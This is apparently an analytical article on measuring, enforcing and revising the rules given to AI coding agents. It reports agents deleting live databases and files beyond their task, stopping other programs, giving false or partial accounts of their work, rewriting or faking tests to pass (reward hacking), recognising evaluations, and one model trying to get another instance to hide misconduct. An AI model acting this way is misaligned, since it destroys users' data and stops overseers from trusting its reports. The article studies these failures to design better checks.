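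Giving an agent a check's output can have the same effect, as in Sharma's test of ContextCov. Once the agent is trying to pass the check, the result is weaker evidence of whether it followed the rule behind the check.

Managers can make this harder by publishing the number of applicable and unjudged cases next to each rate, with a list of changes to the rules and preconditions. If R1 improves from 75% to 95% while its applicable cases fall from 40 to 20, someone should find out why 20 fewer cases applied. A person outside the team can also keep a few checks hidden from the developers and agents. An even simpler option would be to leave the rate out of bonuses and use it only to decide which rules need work.

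### A minimal report for the shop

With invented figures, a quarterly report for the four rules could fit in one table.

| Rule | One case | Judged | Not judged | Broken | Compliance rate (95% interval) | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | a session that installs a library or runs a script | 1,200 | 15 | 36 | 97.0% (95.9–97.8%) | a script that reads the commands |
| R2 | a commit that changes interface code | 400 | 4 | 20 | 95.0% (92.4–96.7%) | an import check |
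| R3 | a session that reports a task done, from a random sample | 300 | 12 | 75 flagged, about 80 after correction | 73.3% (64–82%) | a judge model, tested on 150 labelled cases |
| R4 | an intended deletion | 30 | 0 | 0 attempted, 0 completed | 100% (88.4–100%) | a person, who read all 30 |

The intervals for R1 and R2 are valid only if the two scripts make very few errors, so the team needs to have tested the scripts. The report has no overall score. Below the table, the team should list the model, the harness and the version of AGENTS.md, with the dates of any changes to them during the quarter. The team should also note any large change in the type of work and list incidents separately, whether or not the agent broke a rule.

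Given these intervals, the team has two jobs. The first is to address low compliance with R3, which has the lowest rate. Even the top of its interval is well below the rates for R1 and R2. The second is to gather more data on R4, because its perfect rate is based on the least evidence.

### What would make the rates trustworthy

The checks need independent testing first. For each rule, two people who didn't write the check should label a random sample of cases as followed, broken or not applicable, without seeing the check's verdict or each other's labels. The team can then report how often the two people agreed, how often the check missed a violation and how often it reported a false one. The team should test "not applicable" verdicts separately, because an error there changes the denominator of the compliance rate without producing a false alarm that someone might notice. The team should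 repeat these tests whenever the rule, the model or the harness changes.

A trustworthy rate should also be roughly the same when someone measures it again. Another group could apply its own scripts to the 2,053 instructions in Voria and colleagues' study and check whether it finds that the same ones were never followed. The study also included no runs without the rules, so some of the 1,116 instructions that agents always followed may only describe what the agents do by default.

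Even an accurate compliance rate may not measure what a team cares about. Voria and colleagues, Dang and colleagues, and Tsuchida and colleagues measured whether agents followed rules, but none tested whether higher compliance led to fewer incidents or less rework. A team could check its own records to see whether the rules that agents break most often are the ones whose violations cause its incidents.

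## Whether incidents lead to better rules

Suppose the shop's agent, asked to speed up the tests, resets a test database that three developers share, and they lose a day's work. Somebody will probably add a line to AGENTS.md the same afternoon. The line will help only if the wording of the rules contributed to the reset, and the team can't know that until it has analysed what happened.

### Analysing an incident

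An analysis of the reset would go through these steps:

1. Preserve the record. Before anyone repairs the damage, copy the session record, the rules file as it stood, the permission settings and the database's own log. Put any questions to the agent in a copy of the session, because every answer adds text to the original.
2. Build a timeline of commands, results and approvals. Extend it back to earlier decisions, such as the day somebody gave the agent an account on the shared database.
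3. Find the rule that applied, in the version then in force, and check whether the harness loaded it.
4. Classify the causes. There are usually several, and for each one the team can ask whether the reset would have happened without it.
5. Choose a remedy for each cause worth fixing.
6. Test the remedy, if possible on the task that failed.
7. Set a review date and name the person who will decide whether to keep the change.

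Engineers call such an analysis a postmortem. In *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012), John Allspaw of the online marketplace Etsy argued that people should be able to describe what they did, and what they believed at the time, without fear of punishment. Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) likewise tells teams to look for contributing causes instead of a culprit. Although an agent has no punishment to fear, a developer who left a password in a file does, and that developer's account may be the only evidence of how the password got there.

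A blameless analysis also goes beyond "the model ignored the rule". Like "human error", that explanation may be true, but it doesn't identify anything the team can change. Amazon says it uses a process called Correction of Error to review incidents whether or not customers were affected, so that it can fix problems before they do more damage.

The causes call for different remedies:

| Cause | Evidence for it | Remedy |
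|---|---|---|
| No rule | nothing in the rules file covers the action | write a rule, if the situation is likely to recur |
| Rule not loaded | the harness's log doesn't list the file | fix the loading and leave the wording alone |
| Ambiguous rule | the action is allowed on one reasonable reading | reword the rule and add an example |
| Conflicting rules | another instruction called for the action | remove one, or state which takes priority |
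| Rule loaded but not followed | the rule was clear and the agent had the facts | add a reminder at the right moment, a check or a gate |
| Check missing or wrong | no check ran, or a check passed the violation | write or correct the check, and test it on this case |
| Access too wide | the agent's account could do more than the task needed | narrow the account |
| Agent mistaken about the facts | a command relied on a false belief about the system | correct the document it relied on, or verify the fact before the action |

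Only missing, ambiguous or conflicting rules clearly call for new wording. This fits Aliabadi's log, in which he responded to failures with code more often than with a written rule.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings and customers. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. The founder described the deletion the next day, and the hosting company, Railway, published its own account soon afterwards.

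According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing. When a login credential didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. It found an access token that PocketOS kept in an unrelated file for managing web domains, and used it to send a delete request. Railway's API deleted the volume, which held the live data, in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

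Abdelwahab confirms the command and the use of a stored token. He agrees that nobody had told the agent to delete a database, and says it was trying to fix something unrelated. The two accounts of the task are therefore compatible, but neither explains why deleting storage would have fixed a login problem. Crane published the delete command and the agent's later explanation, but not the rest of the session record.

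The accounts describe different stages of the recovery. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and he had spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the database, as Crane reported in a 27 April post that Tom's Hardware reproduces. Abdelwahab says the customer got all its data back. The permanent loss that Crane feared didn't happen, but his customers had to work without three months of records that Saturday.

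The two sides also disagreed about whether the backups had survived. Crane concluded that they had disappeared with the volume, citing a warning in Railway's documentation that this would happen. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite, and that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface.

Several causes in the table apply:

- **Access too wide.** The token could delete storage, although PocketOS needed it only for domains. Crane says Railway's tokens couldn't be limited. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but that Railway's design didn't make the right choice obvious. Either way, the request would have failed with a token that could only manage domains.
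- **Check missing.** Railway's API lacked the 48-hour delay that protected deletions on its dashboard.
- **Agent mistaken about the facts.** The agent may have believed that the deletion would affect only staging. The evidence for this is its own later explanation.
- **No rule, or a rule not followed.** The agent quoted two instructions. One was never to guess, but the only evidence that it guessed is its own explanation. The other prohibits destructive *git* commands unless the user requests them, and deleting a storage volume isn't a git command. Crane says the project had its own safety rules, but he doesn't set them out, so an outsider can't tell which of the two causes applies.

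The known remedies came from Railway, which added the delay to the API, delayed the deletion of backups and promised to reconsider how people create tokens. Crane called for narrower tokens, backups stored elsewhere and confirmations that an agent can't complete. His post doesn't mention any change to PocketOS's own rules.

Railway's fix, a delay on deleting volumes, also doesn't cover data deleted with a database command. A later customer who had lost data that way asked for the same kind of rescue in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The reply on Railway's forum was that this was a very different scenario, because the PocketOS agent had deleted the whole volume through Railway's API. At the shop, an agent that broke R4 would most likely use a database command too, so the delay wouldn't help.

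### Why the agent's confession is not evidence of cause

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain its action. The agent replied that it had guessed instead of checking and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presents this reply as an on-the-record admission that the agent broke its safety rules.

Some of the reply can be checked against other evidence. The agent did run a destructive command, and by both accounts nobody had asked it to. But the reply can't establish why the agent ran the command, so it can't confirm the agent's claim that it guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A language model writes such an answer from the text in its context, which by then included the deletion and a request to explain its mistake. It would probably have written a similar apology whatever the cause of the deletion.

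Models can also be wrong about how they reached an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the addition, it described carrying the one, as schoolchildren learn to do.

PocketOS could test the confession by giving a different model the session record up to Crane's question, then asking it the same question. If that model also said it had guessed, the original confession would add nothing to the record. Anything the agent wrote about the volume before deleting it would be better evidence, though even that can be incomplete. The team could also replay the session against an imitation of Railway's API, with the volume clearly labelled "production" in half the runs. If the agent deleted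 the volume only when it was unlabelled, a mistaken belief about the volume would be a much more credible cause.

In another incident, Claude Code deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's diagnosis that the command listed three project folders and then `~/`, which stands for the user's entire home directory. Claude also wrote this explanation, but anyone can confirm it by reading the logged command.

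### Other incidents and what changed afterwards

In the code-freeze incident that Dang and colleagues cite, from July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had repeatedly told it not to make changes. The rule was in the conversation and its meaning was plain, so the failure is best classified as "loaded but not followed", together with access that was too wide. The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back, but he tried and it worked. Anyone who had relied on the agent's account would have given up on recoverable data. Replit's chief executive announced two changes that don't depend on the agent remembering an instruction: automatic separation of development and live databases, and a mode in which people can plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

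A more recent case probably began with a mistake about the file system. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* (25 September 2026) describes a developer's claim that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The claim comes from a Reddit post that its author has since deleted, so it deserves some caution. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the agent was rebuilding a test environment that contained junctions, which are Windows pointers to folders stored elsewhere. The agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders and followed them into the live files. It also damaged the project's Git database so badly that the developer lost the file history.

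Neither report mentions any change afterwards. A rule such as "delete only files in the test folder" probably wouldn't have helped, because on this account the agent treated the files it deleted as part of that folder. A check could find each folder's real location before a deletion and block the deletion if the folder lay outside the test environment. The same problem seems to have happened before. cc-safe-setup, a page for a tool that installs safety hooks, lists a case in which Claude followed a junction and deleted a user's entire personal directory. One user's incident improves other people's setups only if someone turns it into a check that they install.

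Amazon's case is harder to establish. In March 2026, the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported that a briefing note, written after outages on Amazon's retail site, said junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools are false. It says only one of the incidents involved AI, when an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. It also says it has updated its internal guidance.

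Amazon may still have tightened other controls. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites CNBC's report of an internal document that promised "controlled friction" in deployments to the most critical parts of the site. NDTV, also drawing on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset". But the sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes remains unverified. If the wiki was the cause, correcting it would be better than adding an approval step, because a senior engineer who trusted the same page might approve the same mistake.

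Amazon does confirm a different change to approvals. It introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems after a December 2025 disruption to a cost-tracking service at Amazon Web Services, its cloud business. As The Stack points out, Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the requirement covers access by agents. The Financial Times linked the disruption to AI, while Amazon blamed "user error", saying a misconfigured role gave an engineer too much access. That role needed narrowing whether a person or an agent was using it.

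In these cases, the confirmed changes were mostly to access, recovery and approvals. The closest to a revised written rule is Amazon's internal guidance. However, incidents usually make the news because the damage was serious, and serious damage tends to call for a control that blocks the action. The news doesn't cover smaller revisions, such as a developer rewording a rule after finding a stray npm file.

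### How often errors lead to rule changes

Ordinary rule revisions are easier to study in large numbers. Cai and colleagues surveyed 99 practitioners, and 77.78% said they change rules to correct AI errors. The researchers also collected 7,310 rules from 83 open-source projects built with AI-based code editors. In those projects' histories, however, correction accounted for only 6.35% of the changes whose reason they could classify.

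Cai and colleagues suggest that people remember irritating errors better than routine edits. That may be true, but the two percentages measure different things. The first is the share of surveyed developers who ever change rules for this reason, and the second is the share of changes made for it. If every developer made one such change for every fifteen others, the survey figure would be 100% and the second figure would be 6.25%.

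The method for classifying changes probably also missed corrections. Of the 1,540 changes, Cai and colleagues kept only the 504 for which three language models all rated the reason as clear. The researchers told the models to treat a match between the rule and the files changed with it as definitive evidence that the developer was synchronising the rules or adding context. A developer who adds "do not use npm" after a bad session, with the commit message "update rules", leaves no such evidence, so the models would probably have marked the reason as unclear. The 6.35% is probably too low, by an unknown amount.

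The 6.35% represents 32 corrections. Developers added a rule in 22 of them (68.75%), modified an existing rule in seven, and deleted a rule in three. Adding a rule is sometimes right, but if the original rule was ambiguous, a second rule leaves the ambiguity in place and may create a conflict.

### Whether the changes improved compliance

Cai and colleagues also measured compliance before and after 160 rule changes. For each change, a judge model examined up to five commits before it and up to five after it. Average compliance rose from 49.14% to 72.13%, an increase very unlikely to be due to chance. Compliance was highest in the commit that changed the rule, at 76.03%, and fell to about 65% by the fourth and fifth commits afterwards.

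The increase varied a great deal by subject:

| Subject of the rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency management | 33.33% | 98.15% |
| Code style | 69.96% | 77.21% |
| System architecture | 71.67% | 75.00% |
| Project documentation | 33.75% | 40.00% |

Cai and colleagues say their study can't establish that the new rules made agents behave better. Compliance could have risen for several other reasons.

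The study had no control group. Projects often become more orderly as they grow, so a similar project that left its rules alone might have improved as well. Developers may also have corrected the code themselves in the commit that changed the rule, which could explain why compliance peaked at that commit. The study doesn't separate human-written code from agent-written code.

In other cases, developers may have changed the code before they wrote the rule. Suppose the shop's developers replace npm with pnpm throughout the project and then add R1 to record the decision. A judge would find npm in the earlier commits and pnpm in the later ones, so the rule would seem to have worked even if no agent ever read it. The jump to 98.15% for dependency rules could easily include cases like this.

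Regression to the mean can also make compliance seem to improve. Suppose an agent breaks R2 at random in 30% of commits, and the team rewords the rule after an unusually bad run of three violations in five commits. Even if the new wording does nothing, the next five commits will contain 1.5 violations on average, so compliance will seem to rise from 40% to 70%. If this explained most of the 23-point improvement, compliance should have dipped just before the rule changes. Cai and colleagues report that it fluctuated between 39% and 50% over the earlier commits, which suggests that regression to the mean isn't the whole explanation.

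The researchers' selection of the 160 changes may also have favoured successful ones. They excluded any rule that developers changed or deleted again within the observation window. This kept the comparison clean, but developers are likely to revise a badly failing rule again within a few commits. This filter removed at most 26 changes, so it can't account for the whole increase. The researchers excluded many more changes because ordinary programs couldn't have checked them, a criterion that would exclude most rules like R3 and R4.

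Even if the rules caused the whole increase, the result would be little evidence about the effect of incidents, because the 160 changes were made for all kinds of reasons. If corrections were as rare among them as among the classified changes, only about ten were made in response to an error. Of the practitioners, 79.80% reported that maintaining their rules improved quality, but 18.18% said that agents often ignored the rules or that the rules had harmful side effects.

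### Testing a revision

A team can get better evidence about its own revision by running the agent again. For the shared test database, the test would go like this:

1. Restore the project to its state before the incident, with an imitation database and the same model, harness and rules file.
2. Run the failing task several times with the old rule. If the agent never resets the database, the team hasn't reproduced the failure, and a clean result with the new rule would prove nothing.
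3. Run the same task with the new rule and change nothing else.
4. Try variations. If the agent used a reset command the first time, give it a task in which a script or a hosting service would do the deleting.
5. Rerun tasks that the agent used to complete, to find out whether the new rule breaks them.

Step 4 matters because people tend to write rules about the last incident. A rule against destructive git commands may stop all of them and still leave an agent free to delete a storage volume. Whoever writes the new rule shouldn't see all the variations beforehand, or they may write a rule that covers only those.

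Step 5 catches rules that do more harm than good. In Dhuri's experiment, one strict line about duplicate requests made Codex CLI fail many of its hidden tests. A stricter R4 could make the agent ask permission before it deletes its own temporary files, and developers would soon approve its requests without reading them. The rerun should therefore include some harmless deletions and count how often the agent asks about them.

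A few successful replays are weak evidence. If the agent resets the database in 4 of 20 runs with the old rule and in none of 20 with the new one, a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. To rule out a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, the team needs 59 runs in a row without a failure. For a ten-minute task, that is about ten hours of agent time, though the team can shorten the wait by running sessions in parallel. That much testing is reasonable for R4 but probably excessive for R1, where the team could make the change and watch the compliance rate.

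Testing an access limit takes far fewer runs, because the outcome doesn't depend on the model's behavior. The team can log in with the agent's account and try to delete an unneeded row. If the database blocks the deletion, it will block the next agent's too, as long as nobody changes the permissions. PocketOS could have tested its domain token this way on an empty volume and found within seconds that the token could delete storage.

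### Growth and retirement of rules

If most corrections add a rule, rules files will grow unless someone also removes rules. In Cai and colleagues' data, 296 of the 1,540 changes (about 19%) were deletions. Only nine of the 504 classified changes were "pruning", the researchers' term for removing obsolete or redundant rules. For most types of rule, additions made up 50–80% of the changes.

Security rules were an exception. Developers rarely changed them, but 61.90% of the changes (about 13 of 21) were deletions. Cai and colleagues suspect that developers give up on vague security instructions and rely on testing tools instead. That would be a sensible reason to delete a rule, but with so few changes it's only a guess, and some developers may have deleted a rule because they found it inconvenient.

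It is hard to know when to retire a rule. If nobody has broken R4 for a year, the rule may be working, the agent may behave that way by default, or there may have been nothing to delete. The team can test the rule by removing it in a copy of the project and running the tasks where it should apply. If the agent still complies, the rule is probably unnecessary for that model. For a rule like R4, however, a rare failure would do too much damage to justify removing the rule to save one sentence.

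The team can do this on the review date set in the original analysis. The reviewer needs to know which incident led to the rule, but most public rules files don't record that. If a check now enforces the rule reliably, the team might shorten the written version to one line. If two rules came from similar incidents, the reviewer can merge them and rerun the task that failed in each incident. The team should keep those tasks even after it retires a rule, because its next model may behave differently without the rule.

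### Rules derived automatically

Language models already help write many rules. In Cai and colleagues' survey, 71.72% of practitioners said they generate rules with AI and then refine them, and 48.48% said they add rules as the AI makes mistakes. Some systems automatically turn mistakes into rules. TellOnce derives rules from developers' corrections, and Aggarwal and Ghalaty describe a loop at Microsoft that derives them from accepted review comments.

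In *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), one model attempts tasks, a second extracts lessons from those attempts, and a third adds the lessons to a "playbook" that the first model reads next time. The paper reports an average improvement of 10.6% over other methods on agent tasks. It measured whether agents completed tasks, not whether they obeyed restrictions or avoided repeating a harmful mistake.

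The same paper illustrates the risk of letting a model rewrite the whole file. In one test of an earlier method, the model condensed 18,282 tokens of accumulated notes to 122 in a single step. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without notes. The playbook avoids this because its entries are added and updated separately. Similarly, the shop could let a model propose a change to a single rule, which a developer could read and accept or reject.

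Automatic derivation can also turn a wrong diagnosis into a permanent rule. A system that read only the PocketOS agent's confession might have written "Verify the volume ID before deleting a volume". That's good advice, but the token would still have been able to delete everything. A system that can only write text will respond to every incident with text, even when the cause is a missing check or an account with too much access. Such a system would be more useful if it proposed a cause from the table, pointed to the evidence in the session record, and let a person choose the remedy.

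### A trial that would settle the question

Nobody has yet shown that teams which revise their rules after incidents have fewer repeats than teams which don't. A randomised trial could test this with incidents of low or moderate severity. After each one, the team would repair the damage, classify the causes, and write down both the rule it would revise and the check or access limit it would add. Only then would a random draw assign the incident to one of three groups:

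- the team revises the written rule
- the team leaves the wording alone and adds the check or access limit
- the team changes nothing for eight weeks

The third group would show how often problems go away by themselves, which a before-and-after comparison can't. Reviewers who don't know the group assignments would then read the records of later sessions and judge whether the same kind of failure recurred in an applicable case. The researchers should also rerun a fixed set of ordinary tasks every week, in case a remedy prevents repeats by making the agent less useful.

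The trial would need about 200 incidents in each group to detect a fall in recurrence from 20% to 10%. Aliabadi logged 118 failures in a single busy repository, nearly all within six weeks, so a few dozen teams could probably supply 600 suitable incidents within several months. The researchers should also compare the groups separately for each cause, which would require more incidents, because rewording may work well for ambiguous rules and do nothing for rules that agents understand but break.

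If an agent deletes customers' orders, the team should narrow its access the same day rather than wait eight weeks. For incidents that severe, the researchers would have to compare the remedies by replaying the session against a mock database.

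## What rules and checks leave uncovered

Even if the shop's agent always obeyed R1 to R4, the shop could still lose orders. Critics of rule-based oversight argue that some of its limits would remain no matter how carefully a team wrote, enforced and revised its rules. They are mostly right, but teams can reduce several of these limits.

### Losses that no rule names

One evening the shop's agent needs to start a test server, but another program on the machine is using the server's network port. The agent stops that program, starts the server, runs the tests and reports the task done. The program it stopped was collecting orders from a partner's website and saving them to the database once an hour, so the shop loses forty minutes of unsaved orders. The agent arguably followed all four rules. R4 is about deleting data, and the people who wrote it weren't thinking about stopping a program.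 A read-only database account wouldn't have helped either, because the orders hadn't reached the database.

*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents disrupt something already in use to complete their own task. In each of its 268 cases, a running program or an existing booking holds something the agent needs, such as a port, a lock file, disk space or a meeting room. Across 17 models in three harnesses, agents completed their own task and disrupted the existing program or booking in 44.5% of runs. GPT-5.5, for example, shut down a live AI service to free a graphics processor for a training job, then reported only that training was running. In 77.7% of the runs with deliberate interference, the agent had explicitly recognised the conflict.

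These figures come from a stress test and don't estimate how often agents cause such damage in ordinary work. Every case forces a conflict, and the agents could stop other programs without any permission prompt. Most cases ran only once for each combination of model, harness and instruction.

Xie and colleagues tested a broader rule by asking agents, in a single sentence, to avoid affecting existing processes or workloads. In 38.2% of runs, agents still finished their task in a way that harmed the existing work.

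At the shop, a broader R4 might read "Do nothing that could lose data without a person's approval". This covers the stopped program, but also restarting the test server, clearing a cache and saving over a file, since each could lose something. An agent that took the rule literally would interrupt ordinary work for approval dozens of times a session. If it took the rule loosely and decided for itself which risks to ask about, the team would be relying on the agent's judgement, which they had been trying to avoid.

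Lawyers have long debated a similar choice between rules, such as a speed limit, and standards, such as a duty to drive carefully. *Law Informs Code* (2022) applies the distinction to AI and says that rules give their author more certainty about outcomes but become brittle in complex systems, while standards stay flexible. Economists have studied the same problem in contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that contracts between people are usually, and perhaps necessarily, incomplete, because they don't specify the intended behaviour in every situation. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) concludes that a complete contract is infeasible in practice for an AI system too.

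People do business under incomplete contracts all the time because laws, customs and a shared sense of what the deal was for fill the gaps. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* proposes research on AI systems that can fill gaps in a similar way. Until agents do that reliably, a team can limit the harm from unforeseen actions by restricting what the agent can reach. If the shop's agent runs in a container that holds only the project and a test database, it can't stop the partner's program, whether or not anyone thought about ports. Someone still has to know where the valuable things are, but there are far fewer of them than there are ways to damage them.

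### Conflicts that no ranking settles

Each rule a team adds may contradict an older one, as happened in Dhuri's rules file. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) describes a search of public files that flagged 28 possible contradictions, 16 of which a researcher confirmed. One project told agents to put components in `packages/ui/components` and, a few lines later, to create them in `packages/components`.

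Aggarwal and Ghalaty found a less obvious conflict at Microsoft. One of their rules required code to close every object of a certain type after use, and a later rule prohibited closing one kind of network client that belongs to that type. They added an exception to the first rule, which was easy because a fact about how the framework works settled the conflict.

If nobody notices that two instructions conflict, something as arbitrary as their order may decide which one a model follows. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested 14 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as two ways of capitalising the same field name. The models followed the first instruction 72–95% of the time, depending on the model, when both were in one message, but only 23–63% of the time when they were in separate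 messages. By a keyword count, at most 2.92% of replies mentioned the conflict or hedged.

The same study tested explicit rankings by giving each instruction a priority number. The models were told that the lower number took precedence. Even with only two levels of priority, no model could have followed the ranking in as many as 95% of usable replies. The tests used short invented scenarios and none of the Claude models, so the percentages may not apply to the shop's agent. But some evidence suggests that order matters in coding sessions too. *One Skill Too Many* (2026) examines skills, which are packages of instructions that a coding agent opens when it needs them. When two skills conflicted, the share of core functions that agents delivered from those required by only one skill was 9.4 percentage points lower if they opened the other skill first.

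A model that followed every ranking perfectly would be limited by the foresight of whoever wrote it. Suppose the shop ranks R4 above everything else. One night the agent discovers that a file of customers' addresses is publicly readable on the shop's website. Deleting the file would end the leak, but R4 requires approval and everyone is asleep, so the addresses stay public until someone wakes up and approves the deletion. The person who put R4 first wanted to prevent harmful deletions and didn't foresee a case where waiting to delete a file would cause harm.

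A ranking can also be right for one conflict and wrong for the next. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) recommends adding an instruction to follow the existing code wherever the documentation conflicts with it, and to report each conflict. That works well when the documentation is out of date. But if the shop has only just adopted R2, and half of its old pages still import from the database layer, an agent following the new instruction would copy the import that R2 forbids.

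The half of that sentence about reporting is more useful. With it, both agents in the study reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs. A team doesn't need to rank every pair of rules if its agents report conflicts and a person settles them, as Aggarwal and Ghalaty did. This should work when the agent can report the problem and carry on, but it is less promising when the agent has to stop and wait, because agents rarely comply with rules on refusal and handoff.

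### Passing a check without serving its purpose

Suppose the shop's checkout adds the delivery charge twice, so a test fails. The agent changes the expected total in the test, reruns the suite and truthfully reports that everything passes. The session passes the check on R3 because the agent ran the complete suite after its last edit. Researchers call changing the test in this way reward hacking, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain a reward. The agent often meets the objective exactly as written, which exposes a difference between the objective and what the person who wrote it wanted.

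In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often coding agents violate instructions to pass tests. They took existing programming tasks and altered the tests to contradict the written description. In one task, the correct answer for an input is 2, but the altered test expects 3. They told agents to follow the description over the tests and not to modify the tests, so any agent that passed must have violated the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the bug-fixing tasks in which one expected result had been changed. It sometimes passed without editing the tests. In one run, it created a value that counted as equal to any text, so two contradictory tests both passed.

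Explicit instructions reduced cheating far more on simple tasks than on realistic ones. Zhong and colleagues told GPT-5 to stop and explain any faulty test instead of bending the code to fit it. Compared with a looser instruction, this cut its cheating rate from 92% to 1% on short programming problems with contradictory tests, but only from 66% to 54% on bug fixes in real repositories. Letting GPT-5 end the run by flagging the task for a person lowered the repository rate to 9%, though the same option did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Judge models caught only 42–65% of the cheating on repository tasks, so they were not a dependable backstop. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

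Cheating can also make it impossible to tell how capable a model is. METR (2026) had this problem in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The 50% time horizon is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running.

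METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. It counted a run as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's result for the model depended almost entirely on how it scored the cheating runs.

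| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have solved some of those tasks without cheating, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR also says the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. It discloses that OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but says the review didn't change its conclusions.

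A team can have the same problem without any flagrant cheating. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests, then ran hidden tests that combined the same features. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests and did much worse on the hidden ones. One produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too harsh, since an agent whose features don't work together may just have built them badly. Either way, the shop's checkout would fail even though its test report looked perfect.

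Defenders of rules have a strong reply, that a team can name the shortcut and offer the agent an honest alternative. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested this with eight models on nine programming problems that had faulty tests or checkers.

| What the agent had | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| A tool for reporting faults | 15.0% |
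| A policy that named the forbidden shortcuts | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

With both, six of the eight models never cheated, and Gomez found no detectable drop in the share of problems solved. A one-sentence instruction against cheating left the cheating rate at 16.9%. Nine problems are too few to show that the effect would hold for other kinds of faulty tests.

A smaller study, *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), shows why a rule needs to name the shortcut precisely. Agents were asked to set up software that needed a package they had no legitimate way to obtain. In one harness, all 16 runs without a relevant rule passed the tests by faking the package. With an explicit rule against this, 15 of 24 still did. Some agents quoted the rule and then reinterpreted it, and one called its fake package "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround". In a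 simpler harness that Matter built, with a direct rule, a reporting tool and an automatic stop after a report, neither of the two models tested cheated in any of its 16 runs. But when he added the same text to another existing harness, all 16 runs cheated. The remedy worked there only after he also changed how the agent called its tools and replaced a prompt that stressed passing the tests.

The shop could therefore add to R3: "If a test looks wrong, leave it unchanged, report it and stop." It could also require a person to approve any change to an existing test. Zhong and colleagues found that read-only tests prevented some cheating, while hiding the tests prevented nearly all of it but also reduced honest success. Neither measure covers shortcuts that nobody has thought of. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) warns that as models improve, they may keep finding shortcuts that are hard to anticipate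 by hand.

### Observed and unobserved conduct

Every compliance rate comes from sessions that somebody observed or recorded, and the agent may behave differently in other sessions. For example, nobody interrupts an overnight session, so a rate calculated mainly from daytime sessions will overestimate compliance at night.

The more troubling reason is that models sometimes recognise a test. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, and an agent in one of Matter's early runs remarked that the repository looked like a test setup. Such recognition makes good results harder to interpret, though it doesn't prove that a model behaves better because of it. METR says it could become more worried if future models show far fewer visible lapses, because the models may have learned to avoid detection. Its concern rests partly on incidents that OpenAI reported, including attempts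 by the model to get another instance to conceal evidence of misconduct.

This argument can be taken too far. If both frequent and rare lapses are bad news, no result could be reassuring. METR avoids this problem by considering how the lapses were found. It was reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught fairly overt misconduct and that OpenAI had shared the incidents, since the same monitoring would probably catch worse tendencies too. The shop can do the same on a small scale by recording every session in the same way and sampling from all of them, including the overnight ones. This removes the difference in monitoring between attended and unattended work. It can't show what the agent would do in a situation that has never arisen, which is another reason to limit access to the live database.

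### Who answers for a loss

If a developer approves a deletion for the test database and a wrong setting sends it to the live one, even a complete session record settles only some of the questions about responsibility.

| What the rule and the record establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| R4 was in force and the harness had loaded it | whether R4 was a sufficient precaution |
| A named developer approved the command | whether the prompt showed enough for a careful person to refuse |
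| The agent's account could delete live orders | who should have restricted the account, unless somebody had that duty |
| The time and the exact command | who compensates the customers |

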